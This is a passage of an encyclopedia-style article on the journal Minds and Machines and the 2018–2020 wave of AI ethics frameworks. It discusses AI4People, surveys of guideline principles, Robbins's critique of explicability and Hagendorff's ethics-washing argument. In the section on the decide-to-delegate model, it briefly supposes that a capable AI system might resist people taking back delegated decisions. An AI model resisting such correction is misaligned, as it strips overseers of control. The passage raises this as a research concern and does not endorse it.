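# The journal Minds and Machines and the wave of AI ethics frameworks, 2018 to 2020

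## The journal and the spread of AI principles

A principles document is a public, non-binding statement of the values that should guide how artificial intelligence (AI) is built and used. Most are short lists of values such as transparency, fairness, safety and respect for privacy. Few existed before 2016. Between 2017 and 2020, companies, ministries, universities, trade unions and the Vatican published well over a hundred, and researchers began to study them as a genre.

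Three of the most widely read papers on AI ethics frameworks and the values behind them appeared in the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines*. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) merged several existing lists of principles into one. In 2020, Thilo Hagendorff asked whether such lists change what engineers do. Later that year, Iason Gabriel asked whose values AI systems should follow. His question belongs to AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals or values they ought to pursue. This task has a normative part, choosing the goals or values, and a technical part, instilling them in the systems.

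### A philosophy journal with a sideline in ethics

*Minds and Machines* started in 1991 as a quarterly on AI, philosophy and cognitive science. It has ties to the Society for Machines and Mentality, part of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy. James Fetzer, the founding editor, ran it until 2000, followed by James Moor until 2010 and Gregory Wheeler until 2016. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher at Oxford, took over in 2016, according to her staff profile at the Oxford Internet Institute. She was editor-in-chief when all three papers appeared. Luciano Floridi, the lead author of AI4People, worked at the same institute.

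Ethics was a minor topic for most of the journal's history. Its *Aims and scope* statement lists ten areas of focus, mostly about knowledge, computation and mentality, with the ethics of AI last. Even in 2018, the year of AI4People, the journal's special issues were on cognitive neuroscience, causality in brain science and what a computer is.

Still, the journal had already published some papers that both sides of the later debate would recognise. One was "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), in which Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that software can be a moral agent without having a mind. It only has to interact with its surroundings, be able to change its own state, and be able to alter the rules by which it does so. Such an agent can do good or harm, and people can correct it or switch it off, but on their view it makes no sense to blame it.

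Three years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published a formal definition of machine intelligence. Informally, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ (with a cap on total reward), V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. The formula has no term for whether the goals are good ones, and an agent could score very highly in pursuit of something terrible.

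In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would still pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as surviving and gaining resources. Together, the two theses give a reason to worry about capable AI even if nobody builds it with malice. The paper became a standard reference in alignment research.

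The journal had few readers in those years. Its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to a recent article, rose from 0.514 in 2016 to 7.4 in 2022. The 2022 figure counts citations to papers from the previous two years, which include Hagendorff's and Gabriel's but not AI4People. It is hard to say how much of the rise those two papers account for.

### The 2017 special issue and two groups of researchers

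In 2017 the journal devoted two consecutive issues to AI and society. The philosophers Paula Boddington and Peter Millican and the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, all from Oxford, edited the second, on ethics and AI. They wrote in *Minds and Machines Special Edition* (2017) that the issue grew out of a workshop at a large AI conference in New York in 2016 and a project supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI.

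The editors saw a place for ethics in a journal about minds because, they argued, ethical questions about AI depend on more basic questions about agency: what an intention is, what responsibility requires, and how a machine's autonomy differs from a person's. They wanted the issue to address those general questions alongside particular cases in economics and law, and they singled out human control over machines as critical.

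Two of the four papers took nearly opposite approaches. Mario Verdicchio and Deborah Johnson argued that talk of "autonomous" machines misleads the public, because every AI system works within a larger arrangement of devices, people and institutions. They thought stories of disaster from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) left out the human cooperation it would require. Kyle Bogosian focused on the machine itself, asking how to program moral reasoning into it when people disagree about morality. He favoured a procedure from the philosopher William MacAskill that treats moral theories as voters and weights each theory's vote by the agent's confidence in it.

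The other two dealt with more practical questions. Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan wrote about trading software in financial markets, where regulators already struggle to tell innovation from manipulation. Ugo Pagallo, who later co-authored AI4People, wrote about robots in law, where it is fairly easy to extend strict liability to machines but harder to extend criminal guilt.

The editors, Boddington and colleagues, replied to Verdicchio and Johnson that public concern about unjust decisions by algorithms seems well founded and does not depend on an exaggerated idea of machine autonomy. They raised a more fundamental objection to Bogosian, suggesting that choosing a procedure to decide between moral theories may be politics rather than ethics, since the problem becomes how to settle the claims of people who back different theories. Gabriel's paper reached much the same conclusion three years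 later.

These exchanges were between two groups of researchers. One group studied the social effects of AI already in use, such as who gets a loan, whom the police stop, and what happens to personal data. A typical case was COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. The other group worked on alignment and worried about systems more capable than any that then existed. Its centres included Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. The two groups had different conferences and reading lists, and each could see the other's problem as a distraction from its own.

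The principles documents leaned heavily towards present problems. In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues sorted 200 such documents by the kind of harm that motivated them. About 47 per cent dealt mainly with present problems such as discrimination and opaque decisions, and under 2 per cent mainly with long-term ones such as misaligned superhuman AI. The remaining half or so mixed the two, but this category covered job losses, autonomous weapons and environmental damage, so a document could fall into it without mentioning alignment.

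### The wave, 2017 to 2019

One of the earliest well-known lists, the Asilomar AI Principles, came from the AI alignment community. The Future of Life Institute published the twenty-three principles in January 2017, after a conference at Asilomar in California. One is that designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure the systems' goals match human values. In November 2017 the Université de Montréal presented a first version of its Montreal Declaration. It revised the declaration after public consultation and issued the final version, with ten principles, at the end of 2018.

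Companies followed in 2018. OpenAI published its Charter in April. Google published its principles in June, after employees had protested against the company's work on drone footage for the Pentagon, and the software firm SAP published its own in September. Sony, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica also issued principles that year. AI4People appeared in November, and an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its guidelines in April 2019.

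Governments then agreed on a list of their own. In May 2019 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on AI, and six non-members signed up too. It has five principles:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. Human-centred values and fairness
3. Transparency and explainability
4. Robustness, security and safety
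5. Accountability

A few days later, a group of Chinese research institutes and companies led by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence issued the Beijing AI Principles. The Chinese government published separate governance principles in June. Neither set of principles dominated discussion in China. In the sample of Chinese academic writing analyzed in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, 21 texts referred to the government's principles and 40 to the European expert group's guidelines. Another 37 cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

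Of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018 alone. They suggest, but do not claim to prove, that scandals contributed to this concentration: the COMPAS story, the first death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber, in 2018, and Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data for political advertising.

### Counting the principles

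With so many lists in circulation, the obvious thing to find out was whether they agreed. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study better known as "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines", made the most influential attempt. (Effy Vayena was also a co-author of AI4People, which is one of the documents in the study.)

No database of such texts existed, so the three researchers at ETH Zurich had to search for them. They began with four web pages that collected links. Boddington kept one of the four and the Future of Life Institute two, so people close to the 2017 special issue had already gathered some of the texts. These pages yielded 27 usable documents. Google searches for phrases like "AI principles" and "ethical AI" added 28, the references in those documents led to 17 more, and 12 new ones turned up before the search closed on 23 April 2019, for a total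 of 84.

One researcher then coded the documents by tagging every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 tags, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers grouped the tags by meaning into eleven clusters. A document counted towards a cluster if it used any of the cluster's words. "Explainability", "disclosure" and "communication", for instance, all counted as transparency.

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half. These are listed below alongside the top five from Corrêa and colleagues. The percentages for Corrêa and colleagues come from Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*.

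| Principle | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Corrêa and colleagues, 200 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 82.5% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 75.5% |
| Non-maleficence (first study); reliability, safety and security (second) | 60 (71%) | 78% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 60 (71%) | 67% |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 68.5% |

The larger review confirms the pattern, with privacy somewhat higher and safety in second place. But it is not a fully independent check, because Corrêa and colleagues took their starting list of principles from earlier reviews, and some of the same documents (Tieto's, Telefónica's, Sage's) are in both collections. Between the two reviews, Ienca and Vayena (2020) examined 116 documents for the Council of Europe in *AI Ethics Guidelines* and found the same five clusters, but they reused the 2019 study's categories.

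The counts also depend on how broad each cluster is. In the 2019 study, the justice cluster includes terms ranging from bias to diversity, accessibility and legal redress, so a document could qualify in many ways. The trust cluster, with 28 documents, contains only one word. Some of the gap between the two counts must come from how the study grouped the terms.

Private companies had issued 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, while Africa and South America were represented only through international bodies. The set contained no Chinese documents, which is less surprising given that the researchers read only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. The Beijing principles came too late to be included in any case. The later review, which added Portuguese and Spanish, found eleven documents from China and seven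 from Latin America, but only one from Africa. The review warns that its method may have missed a good deal, since 17 African Union states already had data protection laws.

The frameworks used many of the same words but often disagreed on what they meant. Nearly all of them included transparency, but Jobin and colleagues found that some documents proposed releasing source code, others stating the system's limits, and others making investments in AI public. Data protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Responsibility appeared in 60 documents, but hardly any defined it. The responsible party might be the developer, the designer, the institution or the whole industry, and the documents disagreed over whether an AI system could itself be accountable, much the same question Floridi and Sanders had raised in 2004. Beneficence,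 the duty to do good, was owed to customers in some company documents and to "all sentient creatures" in the Montreal Declaration.

Some of the demands conflict. Removing bias from a system often requires larger and more varied datasets, while privacy requires that people keep control over their data. A list that includes both fairness and privacy doesn't help developers choose between them unless it also ranks them, and the researchers found it unclear which principles should come first.

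"Alignment" also appeared in these documents, in a looser sense than alignment researchers used. Corrêa and colleagues describe their category for human-centredness and alignment as something of a catch-all for whatever people value. One of their examples, an IBM guide for designers, advises that AI should fit the norms and values of its user group, which a designer could do even if those values were terrible.

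## AI4People: five principles and twenty recommendations

By 2018 there were so many lists of AI principles that another would have added little. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) merged six existing lists into five principles and made twenty policy recommendations, aimed mainly at the European Union.

### Who wrote it, and who paid

Atomium-EISMD (the European Institute for Science, Media and Democracy), a Brussels think tank, launched the AI4People project at the European Parliament on 20 February 2018. In its launch statement, Atomium-EISMD (2018) said the project aimed to draft ethical guidelines to help policymakers, not to define new regulations. A scientific committee of twelve, chaired by Floridi, did the work, and its members wrote the paper with the rapporteur, Josh Cowls. Most committee members were academics, but Francesca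 Rossi worked at IBM Research, Monica Beltrametti at the internet company Naver, and Patrice Chazerand at Digital Europe, a trade body for technology companies.

In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Atomium for its "generous support" and mention a British research council grant to Floridi. *Defining A New Ethics for the Digital Age*, a University of Oxford account of the impact of Floridi's research, states that Atomium funded the project. Atomium-EISMD also lists founding members that supported the project early on, including Audi, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Johnson & Johnson. The authors take sole responsibility for the text, but they thank the project's "partners" without naming them, so a reader would not learn from the article that Google and Microsoft had backed it.

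*AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* was received on 28 October 2018, accepted on 2 November and published on 26 November. It reports the results of a policy project that began in February. Cowls and Floridi (2018) had already published a version of the risks and the five principles in June, in *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*.

### Opportunities, risks and the cost of doing too little

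The committee begins with four things AI could do for people and pairs each with a risk.

| Opportunity | Risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Self-realisation (who people can become) | Devaluing human abilities | Automation frees up time, as the washing machine did, but doctors and pilots may lose skills they need when a system fails |
| Human agency (what people can do) | Removing human responsibility | People come to see automated parole or credit decisions as beyond anyone's understanding |
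| Greater capabilities (what people and societies can achieve) | Reducing human control | Institutions delegate so much that nobody can monitor the systems or correct their errors |
| Social cohesion (how people interact) | Eroding self-determination | A society could use AI to nudge itself towards lower emissions, but people may also change their habits just to suit the machines |

Fear or clumsy regulation could also lead people to use AI too little and miss its benefits. The committee compares this to the public backlash against genetically modified crops. On this view, caution has moral drawbacks too, so a ban is not automatically the safe choice.

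The committee makes a similar case to companies. It argues that ethics has a "dual advantage" because it helps an organisation find uses of AI that the public will welcome and avoid legal but unpopular ones that would seriously damage it later. This gives companies a reason to behave well when the public notices and objects to bad behaviour, but much less reason when a harmful product is profitable and the harm is hard to see. The committee accepts that the advantage depends on public trust and clear responsibilities.

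### Sorting 47 principles

The six source documents were:

- the Asilomar AI Principles
- an early version of the Montreal Declaration
- *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE
- a statement by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission
- five principles from a House of Lords committee
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups

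Floridi and colleagues explain in a footnote that they left out Asilomar's five principles on research and five of the Partnership's eight tenets. The remaining 47 principles include 18 from Asilomar, a list with its roots in AI alignment.

The committee compared the 47 principles with the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (respect people's own choices) and justice (treat people fairly). This approach, reasoning from a few general principles, is called principlism. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress developed it for medicine. No principle automatically outranks the others, so doctors have to weigh them case by case. Floridi and colleagues chose principlism because they thought bioethics was the branch of applied ethics most like digital ethics. Critics soon questioned whether medicine was a good model for the AI industry.

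Under non-maleficence, for example, the committee groups privacy, which takes up much of the heading, with Asilomar's warnings about an AI arms race, recursive self-improvement (a system repeatedly redesigning itself to become more capable), and "upper limits on future AI capabilities".

An advantage of this grouping is that a minister who would never read a paper on superintelligence finds the subject on the same short list as data protection. The heading also covers harm from any source, whether somebody intended it or a machine behaved in a way nobody predicted.

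Leaks of personal data and loss of control over a self-improving AI system need very different responses. Someone whose data leaks can complain to a regulator and perhaps get compensation. Compensation is little use if people lose control of a self-improving system, so precautions, many of them technical, have to be in place beforehand. The Asilomar principle on such systems calls for strict safety and control measures, but none of AI4People's twenty recommendations mentions them.

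Asilomar's "capability caution" is advice to avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become, since experts disagree. Sorting it under "do no harm" also changes its meaning, because a point about forecasting then reads more like a warning about dangerous machines. Floridi and colleagues never quote Asilomar's principle on matching systems' goals to human values, the one closest to alignment.

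### Does a good fit show agreement?

The committee found an "impressive and reassuring degree of coherence and overlap" between the six documents. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because almost any respectable principle fits under "do good" or "do no harm". Six groups that disagreed sharply could have produced lists that fit under these headings just as well.

The committee's sorting shows how loose the headings are. It lists the aim to "benefit and empower as many people as possible" under beneficence when the Partnership states it and under justice when it appears in the Asilomar principles. The committee also writes that all six documents refer to understanding AI and holding it to account, but on this point it quotes only five, leaving out Montreal.

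In the committee's defence, the first four principles did not cover everything, so it added a fifth. It also reports differences between the documents. For instance, it is unclear whether non-maleficence applies to the people who build AI or to the technology itself. The five principles are still useful as a shared vocabulary.

### Deciding what to delegate

In medicine, autonomy is the patient's right to make decisions about treatment. Patients mostly lose it against their will, when illness leaves them unable to decide. People hand decisions to AI willingly, so the committee focuses on who chooses which decisions to hand over. Under its "decide-to-delegate" model, people always keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves. They can delegate a decision for a good reason, such as better results, but they must be able to take it back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

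The autopilot works as an example because the pilot is in the cockpit and knows how to fly. Yet the committee warns that automation may erode skills in aviation, and a pilot who is out of practice may be unable to take over even when allowed to. Many people also have no way to turn the automation off. When a bank hands its lending decisions to an algorithm, the applicant has no part in the decision to delegate. Floridi and colleagues recognise that the power to decide is unequally distributed, and treat this as a matter of justice.

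If Bostrom is right that agents with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves, a more capable system might resist when people try to take back a decision they had delegated to it. The committee says that machine autonomy should be "intrinsically reversible" but does not discuss how to build a system whose autonomy stays reversible.

### The case for explicability

The committee argues that the comparison with medicine fails on the question of who is the doctor and who is the patient. A small number of people design AI, and nearly everyone else lives with the results, often with no way to see how it works. Floridi and colleagues therefore add a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does it work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?).

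"AI4People" argues that the other four principles depend on explicability. People cannot tell whether a system is doing good or harm unless they understand its effects. They cannot sensibly choose whether to delegate a decision without knowing how the system would act in their place. Justice also requires someone to answer for a bad outcome, which means finding out why it happened.

On this argument, explicability differs from the other principles because it matters as a means, whereas doing good matters in itself. Suppose an opaque system diagnoses a disease more accurately than one that doctors can follow. If explicability is only a means to patients' welfare, there is a case for using the opaque system. The committee would need a further argument to show that explicability has value of its own.

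### Robbins's catch-22

The best-known objection to the principle came out in *Minds and Machines* a year later. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, aims at machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. His main argument goes like this:

1. The purpose of requiring explanations is to keep people in control of decisions, so that they can accept, challenge or overrule them.
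2. For this, an explanation has to give the considerations behind a particular decision, and a person has to judge whether they are acceptable.
3. Nobody can judge that without already knowing which considerations are acceptable.
4. Anyone who knows this can write the considerations into ordinary software as explicit rules, which are transparent from the start.
5. So if a decision needs an explanation, there is no need to use machine learning for it.

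Robbins gives the example of a loan application. If the explanation for a refusal is that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood, the bank should discard the decision. If an acceptance is based on low debts and a high income relative to rent, the decision looks fine. But he argues that a bank that can tell good criteria from bad ones could have programmed the good ones in the first place.

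The fourth step is the weak one, because knowing which considerations are acceptable does not tell you how to combine them. Suppose a bank approves twenty factors, each of which can be either high or low. That gives more than a million possible applicants, and no loan officer has a rule for all of them. Machine learning can estimate from past loans how the factors interact. The officer can still overrule the result if an explanation shows that the applicant's neighbourhood decided it, since checking an answer is often much easier than coming up with one.

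Robbins could respond that this only catches crude mistakes, since an officer who doesn't know how much a given level of debt should count cannot tell whether the system gave it too much weight. That is fair, but racial discrimination is one of those crude mistakes, and it is well worth catching. The objection also doesn't apply to the half of the principle about responsibility, because somebody would still have to be responsible for the system even if explanations were useless.

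Robbins has two other objections, which are harder to answer. First, he argues that whether an explanation is needed depends on the decision, not on who makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. Second, he argues that requiring explanations in every case would rule out useful systems in low-risk settings. He cites software that listens to emergency calls and recognises cardiac arrest with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and about thirty seconds faster. Robbins says the software cannot cause harm, though he notes a colleague's worry that operators might stop trusting their own judgement when it raises no alert.

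Robbins concedes that these principles were probably not meant to cover all AI. AI4People's fourth recommendation calls for explanations only from systems that make "socially significant decisions". Robbins replies that once someone specifies which decisions those are, the principle is no longer about AI. But there is a reason to single out AI, because machine learning makes explanations unusually hard to get, even for the people who run the system. The debate continues in the journal, where Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues for requiring explainability.

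### Twenty recommendations

"AI4People" gives policymakers twenty recommendations of four kinds: three to *assess* existing law and institutions, eight to *develop* new ones, six to *incentivise* research and good uses of AI with money, and three to *support* training, codes of conduct and better corporate oversight.

Recommendation 2 is to assess, with public participation, which tasks society should never delegate to AI. This applies the decide-to-delegate model to a whole society and partly helps the loan applicant, who has no say as an individual.

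Recommendation 8 proposes common measures of trustworthiness and a "trust comparison index", so that buyers could compare AI products on safety as well as price. The index might work for a home assistant, but it would do less for someone flagged by a police algorithm, because the police are the ones buying it.

Recommendation 19 is to give company directors better training, set up an ethics committee with internal audit powers, and possibly require a review board that would check new projects against fundamental principles.

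These proposals are more concrete than most principles documents of the time, but they include no cost estimates or deadlines, and many don't specify who should act.

### From the paper to the EU's guidelines

The European Commission set up its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018. AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) came out on 18 December, about three weeks after the AI4People article. The draft clearly shows the article's influence. It lists the same five principles, cites the article, and states that the AI4People project had "proposed and justified" them.

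The two groups also shared members. ALLAI's *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI presented at the EU Digital Day* names Virginia Dignum as a contributor to the guidelines, and Literal's catalogue entry for them, *Building trust in human-centric AI*, also credits Raja Chatila and Rossi. All three were on the AI4People committee, so its ideas had advocates among the guidelines' contributors.

The final version of AI HLEG's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from April 2019, lists four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It no longer includes beneficence, but it keeps explicability, the one principle that AI4People added to the four from medical ethics.

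The AI4People Institute, which continues the project, says that the expert group "fully adopted" AI4People's framework. That is a reasonable description of the five principles in the group's draft, but not of its final list. Atomium-EISMD also says that the Commission created the group on AI4People's advice. People in the project may have given advice early on, but the framework itself was probably published too late to have influenced the decision. According to The Wheel's *Feedback Being Sought On Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the Commission called for applications to join the group in March 2018, a few weeks after AI4People's launch and eight months before the article appeared.

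### Three recommendations and EU law in late 2026

The institute also claims that its work is at the origin of the EU's AI Act, the binding regulation of 2024. The documented link is indirect. The Act's preamble cites the expert group's 2019 guidelines and repeats their seven practical requirements, which include human oversight and transparency, but it does not use AI4People's five principles.

Some of the twenty recommendations resemble later law, but that is weak evidence of influence, because the committee and the legislators both borrowed from older institutions.

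Recommendation 7 calls for ways to compensate people harmed by AI, and suggests an AI ombudsperson, a simple complaints process, and compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of AI. The complaints process has the closest counterpart in EU law, since the AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a national authority. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, which ties the duty to explain to the decision, much as Robbins wanted. The EU has no AI ombudsperson and no general duty to insure AI systems. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The main change is to the EU's product liability rules, which date back to 1985. A revised directive counts software, including AI, as a product, so injured people can claim for defects without proving negligence. Member states have until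 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

Recommendation 9 proposes an EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI, perhaps modelled on the European Medicines Agency, and a system for monitoring products after release. The EU did not create that agency. National authorities share supervision with the AI Office, a part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The makers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The Act is much closer to the proposal on monitoring. Its rules for high-risk systems, which take effect in stages, require providers to track how their products perform in use and report serious incidents. The committee took the idea of monitoring from medicines, where it was already routine.

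Under Recommendation 16, public money would support "lawfully de-regulated special zones" where companies could test AI, modelled on existing test roads for vehicles. The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or with other states, where companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. Britain's financial regulator had opened a sandbox in 2016, two years before the AI4People article. The EU's sandboxes are less permissive than the committee's phrase suggests. Companies that follow the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines, but they remain liable for any damage they cause to others.

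## Do the guidelines change anything? Hagendorff's evaluation

AI4People's influence is clear in EU policy documents, but it is harder to tell whether principles affect the people who build AI. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2020), then at the University of Tübingen, asked whether guidelines influence decisions in AI and machine learning. His short answer was "No, most often not." He compared 22 guidelines, including AI4People's, with one another and with industry practice.

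### Choosing and counting

Hagendorff wanted a smaller set of major guidelines, each meant to cover the whole field, whereas Jobin and colleagues had tried to collect every document they could find. He searched six databases and search engines for phrases such as "AI ethics" and "AI guidelines", followed every link in the first 25 results, and checked the references. He found three more guidelines in an online inventory.

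Hagendorff left out documents that were over five years old, not in English, or about robots, big data or a single issue. He also left out those that concerned only one country, such as the House of Lords report that AI4People had used, but made exceptions for the United States and China. He excluded most company policies as well, apart from well-known ones such as Google's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's. A few organisations account for a large share of the 22 documents that remain. The research institute AI Now wrote four, and two more are versions of the same IEEE text.

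A guideline counted towards an issue if it spent at least a paragraph on it. In very short documents, a brief mention was enough.

| Issue | Guidelines (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 18 |
| Fairness, non-discrimination, justice | 18 |
| Accountability | 17 |
| Transparency | 16 |
| Safety and cybersecurity | 16 |
| Common good, sustainability, well-being | 16 |
| Explainability | 10 |
| Human autonomy | 7 |
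| Diversity among AI developers | 7 |
| Protection of whistleblowers | 3 |
| Hidden costs, such as low-paid data labelling and energy use | 2 |

Industry guidelines tended to cover fewer issues than academic ones, with an average of 9.1 compared with 10.8. Without the two long IEEE documents, the industry average falls to 6.8.

Hagendorff noticed that the most common topics are those with existing or possible technical fixes. Engineers can express privacy and fairness mathematically, and several technology companies already offered tools for reducing bias, but no such tool exists for protecting whistleblowers.

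His own table fits this explanation only loosely. Sixteen guidelines discuss the common good, sustainability or well-being, which nobody knows how to program, while only ten discuss explainability, which engineers have worked on extensively. The law may account for part of the pattern. Many companies already had to obey data protection and anti-discrimination rules, so privacy and fairness were familiar topics.

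He also suggests a link with gender. The psychologist Carol Gilligan argued in the 1980s that men tend to approach moral problems through justice and women through care, and Hagendorff sees the guidelines' focus on accountability, privacy and fairness as a male way of doing ethics. Women made up 41.7 per cent of the guidelines' named authors, but only 31.3 per cent if AI Now, which women lead, is excluded. But AI Now's reports also discuss fairness, so the topic can hardly be distinctively male. They differ from the other guidelines in their attention to the labour and natural resources behind AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Hagendorff (2019), *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, only one of 21 guidelines covered these hidden costs, and it came from AI Now.

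### One reading of a code

Hagendorff relies on a single study for experimental evidence about conduct. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. All read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half then read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

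The participants then worked through eleven scenarios, choosing between two actions or saying they were unsure. In one scenario, a developer could either stay late at the office or download company data to a personal drive and work at home. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any scenario, among either students or professionals.

Hagendorff takes this to mean that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero". The experiment, with 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, is too small to show that. On a question that split people evenly, the code would have had to shift answers by about 27 percentage points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and by more once the researchers had corrected for running many tests. In a scenario about the responsibility to report a problem, 71 per cent of the professionals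 who saw the code chose the first option, against 59 per cent of those who did not, a gap that could be chance or a real effect.

Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. In one, 27 of 29 students with the code and 32 of 34 without it chose to stay late at the office. The control group had read about strong ethical standards, so the study compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no appeal at all. It measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do under pressure from a deadline and a manager.

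Research on codes in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code and two that found no significant effect. A meta-analysis cited in Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) helps explain the mixed results. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. The ACM experiment fits that finding, since it is evidence against the idea that publishing a code is enough, but it provides little evidence about companies that train people in their code and discipline those who break it.

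Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers, drew a milder conclusion than Hagendorff. In a news release from NC State (2018), he called it "admirable" to maintain a code and asked what else the profession could do. The experiment hints that students may learn more from stories of what went wrong than from a list of principles. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would build such software, while some of the others said they would. However, students who follow the news may also differ in other ways.

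Hagendorff's other evidence is the gap between the guidelines and industry practice. Guidelines called for diversity, yet about 80 per cent of professors at leading universities such as Stanford and Oxford were men. Guidelines also called for respect for autonomy, while companies refined their techniques for manipulating users. The guidelines had therefore not achieved their aims, but they may still have had some effect, since most were under three years old and nobody knows what the industry would have done without them.

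### Ethics washing

Hagendorff argues that companies like ethics partly because it is weak, and he borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. A company that breaks its own principles risks little beyond its reputation, in his view, while the principles give legislators the impression that the industry can govern itself. This is the charge of ethics washing, which means using ethical statements to improve an image or delay regulation without changing conduct. His example is the Partnership on AI, whose members included Amazon, Facebook and Google. He argues that companies can point to their membership to deflect calls for binding rules.

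Companies have an incentive to use ethics principles to avoid regulation, but Hagendorff gives no case of a legislature dropping a law because of a company's principles. In the EU, binding legislation followed the guidelines and cited them. It might have come sooner without them, though that is impossible to check. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone project mainly because of an employee protest that began before the company published its principles.

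Floridi had written about the same danger six months after AI4People came out. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, distinguishes five kinds of malpractice:

- *Ethics shopping*: choosing whichever principles justify what an organisation already does
- *Ethics bluewashing*: making misleading claims or superficial changes to look more ethical
- *Ethics lobbying*: using self-regulation to delay, weaken or avoid necessary laws
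- *Ethics dumping*: doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, then importing the results
- *Ethics shirking*: doing less ethical work in places where it seems to bring a lower return

Ethics washing covers both bluewashing and lobbying, which are worth separating because they need different remedies. Certification and public evidence about products can expose bluewashing, while countering lobbying requires good legislation and enforcement. Floridi proposes a shared public standard to counter ethics shopping, and suggests the guidelines of the EU's expert group, of which he was a member. A common standard would make companies easier to compare, but a company could still endorse the guidelines and then ignore them.

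### Better engineers or better rules

Hagendorff wants ethicists to engage much more closely with the technology, an approach he calls "microethics". His example is a proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues for standard datasheets that record how a training dataset was created and what its makers intended it for. Unlike an instruction to be fair, these datasheets give developers information they can use immediately when choosing between datasets.

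Hagendorff also wants to supplement principles with virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character instead of rules. Families, schools and companies would cultivate honesty, courage and empathy in the people who build AI, so that those people notice when a project is wrong and sometimes refuse to work on it. He contrasts this with guidelines that lay down fixed, universal rules. The contrast is a little unfair to AI4People, whose principles come from a tradition of weighing them case by case.

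Virtue ethics is also hard to reconcile with Hagendorff's diagnosis. If commercial pressure overrides an engineer's principles, it can override good character too. Mittelstadt warns that people who act virtuously will often suffer for it personally in companies that discourage whistleblowing. Legal protection would reduce that harm, but only three of the 22 guidelines Hagendorff reviewed discuss it. He calls for new laws, independent audits and bodies to handle complaints and compensation, but spends only a few lines on them. Given his own account of what drives the industry, these look like stronger remedies than virtue ethics.

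### Why principles worked in medicine

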